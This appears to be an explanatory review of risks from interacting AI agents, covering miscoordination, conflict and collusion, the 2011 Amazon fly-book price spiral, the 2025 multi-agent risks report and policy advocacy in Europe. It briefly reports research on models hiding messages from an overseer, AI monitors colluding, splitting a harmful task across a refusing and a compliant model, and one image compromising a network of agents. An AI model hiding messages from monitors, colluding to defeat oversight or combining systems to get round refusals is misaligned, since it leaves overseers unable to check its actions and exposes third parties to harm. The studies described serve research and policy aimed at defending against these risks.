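# Risks from interacting AI agents in government reports and policy forums

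## What are risks from interacting AI agents, and which bodies could act on them?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model like those behind chatbots, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Companies already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. As their suppliers and customers adopt agents too, the agents increasingly deal with one another, and these interactions can cause harm even when each agent is acceptable on its own. Since 2025 a small group of researchers and foundations has tried to get governments, scientific panels and arms-control forums to recognise this risk.

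### Basic terms

An agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes a system that plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and starts again. An agent restocking a warehouse could ask one supplier for a quote, find that the supplier has sold out, and try another.

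A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, even if different organisations run them. In *When AI agents interact*, written for Australia's National AI Centre, Solomon (2026) gives the example of a business's agent placing a purchase order with a supplier's agent. Agents can also form such a system without exchanging messages, for example by editing the same file. Two running copies of a single agent count too if each can affect what the other does.

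The usual division of what can go wrong comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and has three parts:

- Miscoordination: agents with compatible goals fail to act together well. A company's chatbot passes a travel request to a booking agent without naming the departure city, and the booking agent assumes head office and buys a ticket from the wrong airport.
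- Conflict: agents with differing goals harm one another or third parties when a better outcome for all was available. Personal assistants each reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can choose later, and other diners find nothing free.
- Collusion: agents cooperate in a way that harms others or defeats the purpose of the system they are in. Several shops' pricing agents, each with the sole instruction to maximise profit, settle on high prices because rivals match every cut, and shoppers pay.

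"Conflict" here is much wider than violence, and "collusion" does not require that anyone intended it.

### Why testing agents one at a time can miss the danger

Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation. A 2011 episode involving software far simpler than any modern agent shows that such testing can miss problems that arise when systems interact.

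The biologist Michael Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a researcher in his lab went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, profnath at $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook at $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explained that Amazon let outside sellers set prices with algorithms that took competitors' prices into account.

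Eisen watched the listings and worked out the two sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. From the prices alone, Eisen inferred a plausible business reason for each rule. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. He suspected that bordeebook did not have the book and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, with the markup covering the cost of buying a copy elsewhere.

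Suppose a tester had checked each rule against a rival whose price stayed at $100. Profnath's rule moves to $99.83 and stops. Bordeebook's moves to $127.06 and stops. Neither result would worry anyone. Put the two rules together, though, and each full round multiplies the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of almost 27% a round, or a doubling about every three rounds. After *n* rounds the price is the starting price times 1.2684 to the power *n*. Starting from the two prices that Eisen's laboratory first saw, the rules give:

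| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 3 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,021 |
| 4 | $4,478,395 | $5,690,200 |
| 5 | $5,680,526 | $7,217,614 |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 |

The actual prices fit these figures very closely. Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57 for bordeebook's copy on the second day, less than a dollar from the figure for round 2. The highest price he saw, on 18 April 2011, was $23,698,655.93, about $41 below the figure for round 10. Then somebody noticed, and on 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so its rule seems to have still been running.

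The price climbs without limit if the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. If a rival had undercut bordeebook by a quarter (a multiplier of 0.75), prices would have fallen by about 5% a round, even with the same 27% markup. Inspecting bordeebook's rule alone therefore could not have shown whether it was safe to run, because that also depended on the multiplier in the other seller's software.

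Either seller could have prevented the price escalation with a price ceiling, and Eisen remarked that neither algorithm had a sanity check. A tester could have found this flaw in one algorithm alone by entering a rival price of $2 million, but would have had to think of trying that price for an out-of-print biology book. The interaction between the two algorithms produced that input. With two fixed multipliers, the worst case is easy to find on paper. This is harder for agents built on language models, which adapt to one another and whose rules nobody can write down in advance.

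In an earlier study, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Gradient Institute wrote, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises organisations that deploy agents to test them together, even where each agent has already passed its own evaluation. Such testing is hard because, as Reid and colleagues point out, failures that arise from interaction often need many rounds to appear, the possible states of the system multiply with each added agent, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes on different runs. Researchers therefore rely on simplified simulations, which differ greatly from real use.

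It is much less clear how often such failures happen outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts, describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited. One reason may be that there is not yet much to observe. Reid and colleagues, who consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, describe deliberate coordination between agents as still rare in mid-2026. It is also unclear how new the problem is. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its summary *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), states both that these are "entirely new types of failure" and that none of the failure modes is entirely new. The second statement is easier to defend, because runaway prices, cartels and overused commons all existed before AI. Agents add speed, scale and fewer chances for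 a person to step in.

### One organisation or several

Profnath and bordeebook were separate businesses. If one shop had owned both listings, its staff could have run the two rules side by side, seen the jump in the first round and switched one off. Here, "cross-provider interaction" means dealings between agents that different organisations built or run, where none of those organisations sees the whole interaction. These dealings are harder to govern for several reasons.

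Testing is the most obvious difficulty when agents belong to different organisations. A company can put all its own agents in a sandbox, but usually not a competitor's. Investigation is also difficult, because each organisation logs what its own agents did, and an investigator cannot match those records unless the organisations have agreed on shared identities and a shared log. Each organisation also has authority only over its own side of an interaction. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the seller has a deal and may already be shipping goods, so the buyer has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

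Incentives may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, at least for collusion. Most software failures hurt the company that runs the software, so it has a reason to look for them. But when pricing agents collude to keep prices high, the companies that run them profit at their customers' expense and have little reason to look for the problem.

Interactions between agents from different providers can still be governed. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share: one organisation controls everything, several organisations follow agreed rules, or no one is in charge, as on the public web. They compare the middle case to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because a shared framework covers both. A marketplace can provide such a framework for pricing agents. Amazon had authority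 over both listings of the fly book, and a marketplace in its position could watch for prices that drive each other up or down and automatically suspend the listings, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

The open web has no such host. A company can also end up in this third situation without choosing it, because a customer-service agent it designed for human customers may instead deal with a customer's agent.

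### Which bodies could act

Where no single company can fix a problem, outside bodies become important. Their powers differ a great deal.

Scientific assessments collect and weigh evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, backed by more than 30 countries, is the main one for AI. It aims to inform policy, but its influence depends on how other bodies use it because it makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about the 2026 edition.

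AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI, study its risks and give advice. Britain's, called the AI Security Institute, gets access to leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*. These agreements give the institute no power to demand a model. In Australia, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced that the Australian AI Safety Institute had chosen the study by Reid and colleagues as its first publication.

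Legislatures can pass binding laws, and regulators can write and apply binding rules within the powers those laws grant. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most prominent example. Competition authorities, which police cartels and other anticompetitive conduct, can investigate companies and, depending on the country, fine them directly or take them to court. But legislators wrote competition laws with human conspirators in mind, and Hammond and colleagues warn that some forms of AI collusion may fall outside them.

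Arms-control forums, where states negotiate with each other, are relevant to machine-speed escalation, in which opposing automated systems respond to each other's moves faster than people can understand or stop them. One example is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, which has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). But the convention's 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported.

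### Mention, guidance, duty, enforcement

Some mentions of a cause in official documents matter far more than others, though its advocates tend to count them all as progress. A four-step scale helps to tell them apart, and the fly book can illustrate the scale.

The first step is mention, where an official text names the risk. For example, a government report might note that two pricing algorithms can drive each other's prices up, but go no further. The text must describe harm that arises between agents, so a warning that an agent may make mistakes does not qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* qualifies because it names both coordination failures and conflict between agents.

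An official text gives guidance, rather than just mentioning the risk, when it advises someone to take a particular action. For example, a consumer agency might recommend that sellers cap the prices their algorithms can set. Solomon gives guidance by advising organisations to evaluate their interacting agents together as a system. The study by Reid and colleagues is harder to classify. The Australian government paid for it and published it, and it lists many possible controls, but it expressly prescribes none of them and includes a disclaimer that it commits the government to nothing. It is better described as support for guidance than as guidance.

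A text creates a legal duty to address a risk if a person or company that ignored it would be breaking the law. A statute obliging sellers to cap algorithmic prices would create such a duty. Voluntary agreements do not, and neither do a marketplace's own terms, which bind sellers only by contract. It is often harder to tell whether a duty covers the interaction between agents or only each agent on its own. A law that made every seller test its own algorithm against a rival with a fixed price of $100 would create a real duty, but it would not have stopped the price of the fly book from reaching $23 million.

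Enforcement, the last step, means that an authority has applied a legal provision to a named party and issued a decision, such as a fine, an order or a judgment. An open investigation is not yet enforcement.

Not every case follows the steps in order. A competition authority could punish collusion between pricing agents under an old general statute that doesn't mention AI. Other processes can stay between steps for years. In November 2026 the members of the weapons convention agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that they gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and left the instrument's legal nature for later recommendation. Depending on that choice, the same text could become either guidance or a legal duty.

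## What did the 2025 multi-agent risks report argue?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* appeared in February 2025 as the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on AI and problems of cooperation. Hammond and colleagues argue that risks from several agents differ from the risks of any one agent, and that work on single agents will not necessarily reduce them. They introduce the division of these risks into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and present thirteen case studies and a list of proposals. The classification is stronger than the evidence, which comes mostly from small experiments.

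### Authors and origins

Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, led a group of 44 authors from universities, research organisations and companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The range of authors shows broad interest in the subject, but according to a note on the first page, they and their employers do not necessarily agree with every claim.

The report's organisers held preliminary discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. The Cooperative AI Foundation presented the report as a basis for further research and policymaking in its announcement of 19 February 2025, *New Report*.

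The report built on two research agendas from 2020. One of them, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for technical and governance measures to prevent conflict between very powerful AI systems. The center's unusual motive was to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, and it considered strategic threats by powerful agents to be among the largest potential sources of such suffering. As the center pointed out, people who don't share that priority can still want agents that cooperate. Jesse Clifton, who wrote the agenda, later co-led the part of the 2025 report on conflict.

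*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) started from the benefits of cooperation. It aimed to build machines and tools that help people and AI systems work together, though it also listed exclusion and coercion as possible downsides. Hammond and colleagues added collusion, where cooperation itself is the problem, and focused more on how failures happen than on the skills that would prevent them.

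### How the three failure modes differ

The report distinguishes three failure modes by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their goals agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate, when we want cooperation, between agents with the same goal. Conflict is the same failure between agents whose goals only partly overlap. Collusion is cooperation where we want competition. Agents with completely opposed goals have no cooperation to achieve, because one can gain only what another loses.

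Hammond and colleagues ran their own experiment to illustrate miscoordination. They gave two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 extra training on how to pull over for an emergency vehicle, one on the American convention of moving right and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. When the two models shared a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance behind them, they blocked it in 31 of 40 runs, while a pair without the extra training blocked it in 2 of 40. Each specialised model was following the rule it had learnt, so testing it only with drivers from its own country would not have revealed the problem. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicles, with complex sensors and continuous steering, might behave differently.

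The report defines conflict more technically, as any outcome that agents with partly overlapping goals could have improved for at least one of them without making another worse off. Suppose two companies' agents share a computer network. If both agents show restraint, each company gains 3. If both take as much capacity as they can, each company gains 1. If only one does, its company gains 4 and the other gains nothing.

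If both agents grab capacity, the outcome counts as conflict, because restraint by both would have given each company 3 instead of 1. The lopsided outcome of 4 and 0 does not count, because any change would leave the winner worse off. The definition therefore covers waste but not unfairness, so it fits extortion awkwardly, though Hammond and colleagues list extortion as a form of conflict. If the victim pays and the extorter never has to carry out the threat, money has changed hands but little may have been wasted.

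In the network example, both agents do exactly what their owners want. Hammond and colleagues therefore write that alignment, meaning that an AI system acts on the wishes of the person or organisation it works for, is not enough for safety. They cite an experiment by Piatti and colleagues (2024), who had groups of language-model agents manage a shared lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

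Collusion can also do harm outside markets, because many AI safety proposals rely on one AI system to check another, and the check fails if the two cooperate. Motwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that an equally capable overseer would miss it, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time. The researchers had told it to hide the message, so the result is evidence that GPT-4 can do this but doesn't show how likely it is to do so without being told.

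Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating, but they think conflict and collusion could get worse because more capable agents can pursue clashing or harmful goals more effectively. Their forecast about miscoordination may be too optimistic. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) concludes that making single agents more capable will not automatically make them good at dealing with other agents.

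### Seven risk factors

The failure mode depends on the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to failure largely regardless of those goals. The factors overlap, and one failure can involve several.

**Information asymmetries.** One party to a deal often knows something the other does not and has a reason to hide or distort it. A buyer who can't trust a seller's description of a used car may refuse to buy a good one, so both lose. Faster communication does not solve this because it does not remove the incentive to lie. In an experiment by Shearer and colleagues (2023), a trading agent that had learnt only to maximise profit began to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about market conditions.

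**Network effects.** Small errors can grow as they pass from one system to another. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If accuracy fell at a constant rate, each rewrite lowered it by about 6% of its previous level, a loss that an editor checking a single rewrite might well accept.

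**Selection pressures.** Training, competition and customers' choices all favour some behaviours over others, and the favoured behaviours may not be the ones society wants. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a repeated cooperation game over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. The models had similar capabilities, so a capability test would not have predicted the difference. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is of little use now.

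**Destabilising dynamics.** Agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops, as the two booksellers' algorithms did. Hammond and colleagues mention that episode in a footnote, but their main example is the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden stock market fall to which trading algorithms contributed. A theoretical example is Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. It leads a single agent to the best strategy under modest conditions, but several agents using it at once can keep cycling through strategies in response to one another and never settle.

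**Commitment and trust.** Agents that cannot make believable promises miss out on deals that would benefit everyone. But the ability to make believable promises also lets agents make believable threats. Ransomware, for example, earns more if victims are confident that paying will restore their files. A historical example is the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Such a system deters attack because it is hard to stop, but this also makes a false alarm very dangerous.

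**Emergent agency.** A group may show abilities or goals that none of its members has, as when termites build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues imagine a social network whose moderation bots each have a harmless task, such as filtering out content that users dislike, but together shift users' political views. Emergent agency is the only factor without a case study. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of it "necessarily quite speculative" and know of no example involving advanced agents.

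**Multi-agent security.** Attackers can spread an attack through a network of agents or divide it among several systems. Gu and colleagues (2024) showed in an experiment that one doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of steps this takes grows only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take about 20 steps.

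The most striking figure in the 2025 report concerns attacks divided among AI systems. It comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which studied what a person can do with two models when neither would complete a harmful task alone. One model was highly capable but refused harmful requests, while the other was less capable but more likely to comply. The person gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the task to the first model and the easy but plainly harmful parts to the second. On one type of harmful programming task, the pair succeeded in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

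That result is good evidence that testing a model in isolation cannot show it to be safe from misuse. It is much weaker evidence about what agents do to each other, because a person decided to combine the models. Hammond and colleagues themselves describe the case as an accumulation of abilities, not as emergent behaviour.

The rest of the evidence has limits too. Of the thirteen case studies, ten are experiments and three concern real systems or events: petrol pricing in Germany, the Flash Crash and automated military systems. None of the three involved agents built on language models. The authors ran three of the experiments themselves because they found no suitable historical example or published result. Together the cases are good evidence that these failures can happen, but they give almost no information about how often they will.

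### What the authors wanted done

Hammond and colleagues group their recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. Evaluation means testing agents with many different partners, looking for dangerous abilities that appear only in groups, and checking whether simulations match real use. Mitigation includes secure ways for agents to communicate and ways for them to reward each other for cooperating. Collaboration means learning from fields that already deal with many interacting parties, such as finance and cybersecurity. Researchers and developers would do most of this work.

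The case for government action rests on incentives. A company that makes its agents safer for others to deal with pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so companies acting alone will probably do too little. The proposals that governments, regulators or AI safety institutes could take up are:

- Research: fund studies of these risks, offer prizes and build shared facilities for experiments.
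- Joint testing: help competing developers test their agents together, which they may otherwise avoid for fear of exposing commercial secrets.
- Documentation: encourage or require records of which AI systems depend on which others, so that a flaw in a widely used model is easier to trace.
- Infrastructure: support tools such as incident reporting, which companies have little commercial reason to provide.
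- Safety-critical sectors: set security standards for multi-agent systems and require automatic pauses when their behaviour passes set limits.

Hammond and colleagues mostly present these as options rather than demands, usually writing "could", and they leave open what restrictions on multi-agent systems should contain and where they would be feasible. One suggestion contradicts another part of the text. In the chapter on collusion, they report that a larger minimum step between prices can hinder collusion among algorithms, but in the section on governance they suggest a smaller step and cite the same study. A financial regulator would have to check that study before acting on the suggestion.

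### Does policy need a separate category?

Some researchers already treat multi-agent risks as a category. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests based on game theory, states that they are increasingly recognised as distinct. Two other studies use a list of AI risks in which multi-agent risks have their own entry: *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, and *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of what the world's largest companies publish about AI risks. But a category that helps researchers sort documents is not necessarily one that governments should organise policy around.

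Critics can fairly object that much of the danger is still speculative. The Cooperative AI Foundation conceded in its announcement that most of the dynamics in the report had not yet emerged. The best reply is that preparation takes time. Responding in *Position* to a similar complaint about governance that looks beyond individual models, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that governments will be unprepared if they wait until the current approach has clearly failed. This is persuasive for research and joint testing, which are useful even if the risks turn out to be small, but less so for binding restrictions, which nobody can design well without knowing which failures are common.

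Another objection is that existing law already applies. Goemans and colleagues note that product liability, consumer protection, data protection and sector-specific rules often make the companies that build AI systems responsible for managing risk. Hammond and colleagues argue that a court may find nobody liable for harm by an agent if neither its developer nor its user intended or should have expected it. They add that it may be unclear how to divide responsibility when several agents contribute to the harm.

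Only the second gap is specific to multi-agent systems, and the authors think an existing doctrine, joint and several liability, could help close it by letting a victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. The first gap would remain, but it exists even with a single agent, so the liability argument supports clearer law on AI agents in general more than special rules for their interactions. The threat of a lawsuit can help prevent harm by giving each company a reason to be careful with its own agent, but it does not bring two competitors together to test their agents beforehand.

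The hardest objection to answer is that interaction between agents only makes other risks worse. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. On this view, the people who already work on cybersecurity should deal with a cyberattack by a hundred agents. Another expert in the same survey suspected that interaction could be a key way people lose control of AI, which would make it important but still a cause of an already recognized risk.

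One reply to this objection, from *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), is that some hazards are entirely absent when agents operate alone. The driving experiment supports this, since each model followed a sensible rule and only the combination blocked the ambulance. Collusion also needs at least two parties. But the objection fits other cases well. A single model that kept rewriting its own article could lose facts in much the same way as a chain of models. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with one system, and by that standard it is doubtful that the news experiment belongs in their report.

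Risks from interaction can also be taken seriously without being given a separate category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes "single agent or multi-agent" one of several questions to ask about every risk. Goemans and colleagues place miscoordination, conflict and collusion under "agent governance", which covers both what people delegate to agents and how agents interact. They cite the 2025 report for this, but their support is not entirely independent because Sébastien Krier is an author of both papers.

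Asking the question of every risk works well for cyberattacks or misinformation, where a responsible team already exists, but not for a failure like the blocked ambulance, which is not the responsibility of either model's maker. The case for a separate category is therefore strongest in testing, where someone has to take responsibility for running the agents together. It is weaker in law, where most of the gaps that Hammond and colleagues identify either also concern single agents or require changes to existing rules.

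*GT-HarmBench* points out that earlier tests concentrated on conflict and missed miscoordination. The definition of multi-agent risks in the expert survey and the company study also omits miscoordination, naming only conflict and collusion. A category that includes only risks can also hide benefits. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that adding agents may sometimes reduce the failures of a single agent, and Hammond and colleagues admit that they almost entirely neglected such advantages. A regulator who treated every additional agent as a hazard could discourage a company from using a second agent to check the first.

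## How was the argument taken to governments and expert bodies?

In the year and a half after the 2025 report, staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation responded to a European consultation, spoke at closed meetings, ran workshops and wrote articles for people who work on AI policy. They concentrated on Europe, where new rules gave them specific texts to try to change.

Several of their requests are older than the report. *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of discussions at a retreat in California, already included IDs for AI agents, tests of several agents together, and clear liability when more than one agent is involved.

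### Submissions and articles

The foundation's main written submission went to the European Commission. On 26 September 2025, the Commission asked for comments on draft guidance about how companies should report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz described their response in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026). They objected that the draft assumed a single system was behind each incident, and they wanted the guidance to cover harm from interactions between systems.

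The Commission also heard from BSA (2025), a software trade association, which asked it to keep the definition of a serious incident proportionate and to align the new reports with existing ones. BSA's request for a proportionate definition is at odds with the request to count harm that builds up across many agents, which would widen the definition.

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, who both work for the foundation, had already appealed to Europe in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (2025), an article for the technology policy website Tech Policy Press. Its central comparison is with shipping. A cargo ship sailing from China to Europe crosses several jurisdictions and passes competitors' vessels. It can do this safely because ships broadcast their identity and position, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to cooperate, and crews follow shared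 rules for avoiding collisions. For agents, the article proposed unique IDs, registries of models and central reporting of incidents. It suggested the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a possible starting point for international rules.

The comparison works best for miscoordination. Two ships that meet head-on both want to avoid a collision, so a rule that each turns right is enough. A similar rule would have kept the two driving models in the 2025 report from blocking the ambulance. Such rules help much less with collusion, because companies can profit when their pricing agents keep prices high, whereas no shipowner profits from a collision. Ships are also easier to police than agents, because they take months to build and must eventually enter a port, where officials can board them, while one person can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes.

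Other organisations have made related arguments to different audiences. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, warned that connecting AI agents to one another would make it harder to predict how a cyber-incident might spread or escalate.

### Meetings and workshops

The Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, met in London on 4 December 2025. According to its organiser, The Future Society, the speakers included Juha Heikkilä of the Commission's AI Office, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, and Stephen Clare, the lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The evening before, the foundation held a reception for the speakers at the House of Lords, where its staff could meet people who write or advise on official texts.

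The Cooperative AI Foundation raised the subject of interacting agents in both of the conference's closed sessions, according to its staff's account, *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025). One session discussed "red lines", uses or behaviours of AI that every country would treat as unacceptable. The foundation pointed out that several agents could together create a biological danger even if each agent's contribution looked harmless. In the other session, on serious incidents, it argued that networks of agents could spread an attack or escalate a crisis. In both cases it wanted someone to monitor groups of agents as well as individual ones.

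Little of this appears in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the organisers' summary of the incident session, which 36 experts from 12 countries attended. None of the summary's ten main headings is about interacting agents. One passage discusses harm from the combined decisions of several parties, but those parties are the companies that develop, adapt and deploy AI systems. The session's rules barred the organisers from attributing remarks, so the summary cannot show who raised which point.

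The Cooperative AI Foundation had more control over the agenda at a workshop it ran in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The workshop took place at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. About 40 experts in governance, law, ethics and technical research took part, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). A follow-up seminar in September 2026 included Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee that drafts technical standards for AI. Companies will look to those standards when they work out how to comply with the AI Act.

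A workshop in Brussels, which Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, helped to organise, produced the most specific requests. Maartje Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian research institute Mila who also works for Microsoft AI, drew on it for a policy brief, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. The brief makes nine recommendations and names a lead body for each. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, leads or shares the lead on eight of them.

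In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2025 report, held another workshop, on infrastructure for interacting agents. AI Frontiers reported that its 25 participants included people from standards and regulatory bodies. The proposals that followed again included agent IDs, along with "model deployment cards" that would record how agents behave once they are in use.

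Many of the same people worked on these efforts. Marta Bieńkiewicz of the foundation co-wrote both articles and the submission to the Commission, and reviewed Nugteren's brief. Smakman commented on drafts of the memo that came out of the Paris workshop. An official who found the same advice in the articles, the brief and the memo would therefore be hearing it from one network rather than three independent groups.

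### The five actions in the 2026 memo

The Cooperative AI Foundation published the Paris memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, in September 2026. The foundation's *New Memo* lists the Paris memo's five areas for action: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. Nugteren's brief covers many of the same topics and is more precise about who would have to act.

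One proposal is to give agents standard IDs and to record the models behind them in registries. Nugteren wants European standards bodies to write the specifications, including rules for logging interactions between agents from different providers. Developers would then have to issue the IDs, and marketplaces and other services would have to check them. The technology is at an early stage, but the larger obstacle is that nobody has to use it. Srinivasan (2026) argues that without agent identity no other record can connect a harmful action to the responsible developer, and that the law does not yet require it. She proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced.

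To evaluate these risks, developers and testers would run agents together in sandboxes and look for conflict, collusion and manipulation. This is difficult because there are so many combinations. 100 agent products make 4,950 possible pairs, larger groups add many more combinations, and agents with memory change as they are used. Nugteren accepts that no company can test its agent with every other agent. She recommends testing types of situation instead, such as competitive pressure or conflicting instructions, and requiring companies to state where they have done no multi-agent testing. That disclosure would be cheap, and buyers would at least know what had not been tested.

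Monitoring would require someone to watch agents continuously, with automatic ways to contain problems because people may be too slow to step in. The open web has no host to do this, so whoever did it would also need the authority to stop another company's agent and would be responsible for any losses from a false alarm.

Companies would report incidents early enough to prevent wider failures. To do this, they would need to know what happened. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Those researchers had the full logs, while a company investigating a real incident involving more than one provider would usually have only its own logs.

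Companies also have reasons to withhold information. The Future Society notes that disclosure can bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and reputational damage, and that competition law makes rivals wary of sharing information. It recommends exempting exchanges of safety information from that law. The exemption would need narrow limits for interacting agents, because rivals discussing how their pricing agents respond to each other could use the conversation to fix prices.

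Legislators, insurers and public buyers would create incentives for careful behaviour. Liability is hard to apply when perhaps nobody was careless. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for injured people to prove their case, but withdrew it in early 2025.

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers have mostly not priced the risk from AI agents, and some policies now exclude it. Many agents also depend on the same few models, so one flaw could lead to many claims at once. Procurement looks like the quickest of the three tools, since a government can put conditions in its own contracts without a new law. Nugteren suggests that the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency write templates for these conditions, though contract terms would bind only the suppliers who sign them.

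The five actions depend on one another. Reporting and liability depend on knowing whose agent did what, so they will work poorly until identification works. Evaluation can start now because a laboratory knows which agents are in its own sandbox.

### Money for research

In June 2026 the foundation and its partners began offering money for some of the research that these actions would need. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), dated 11 June, announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. The other partners are the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is also providing support.

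The call covers test environments, the behaviour of large groups of agents, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and ways to oversee agents in use. These subjects match the memo's first three actions well, but not those on reporting or incentives. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers grants of up to $1 million for projects lasting one or two years. It excludes lobbying and research that focuses on advocating specific legislation. The grants therefore cannot fund the campaign itself, though they could fund research that provides evidence the campaign has lacked.

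Applications closed in August, and the funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026, so the call has not yet produced findings. Google DeepMind also develops AI agents and would have to follow any rules that resulted from this work. Its involvement shows that a leading developer takes the problem seriously, but also makes independent research more important, particularly on questions where safety would cost developers money.

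### How influence could be traced

The Cooperative AI Foundation has been cautious about claiming results. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025), it explained that it was reporting mainly on activities because its work typically takes years to have measurable effects. An outsider who wants to know whether the advocacy changed an official text can look for four kinds of evidence.

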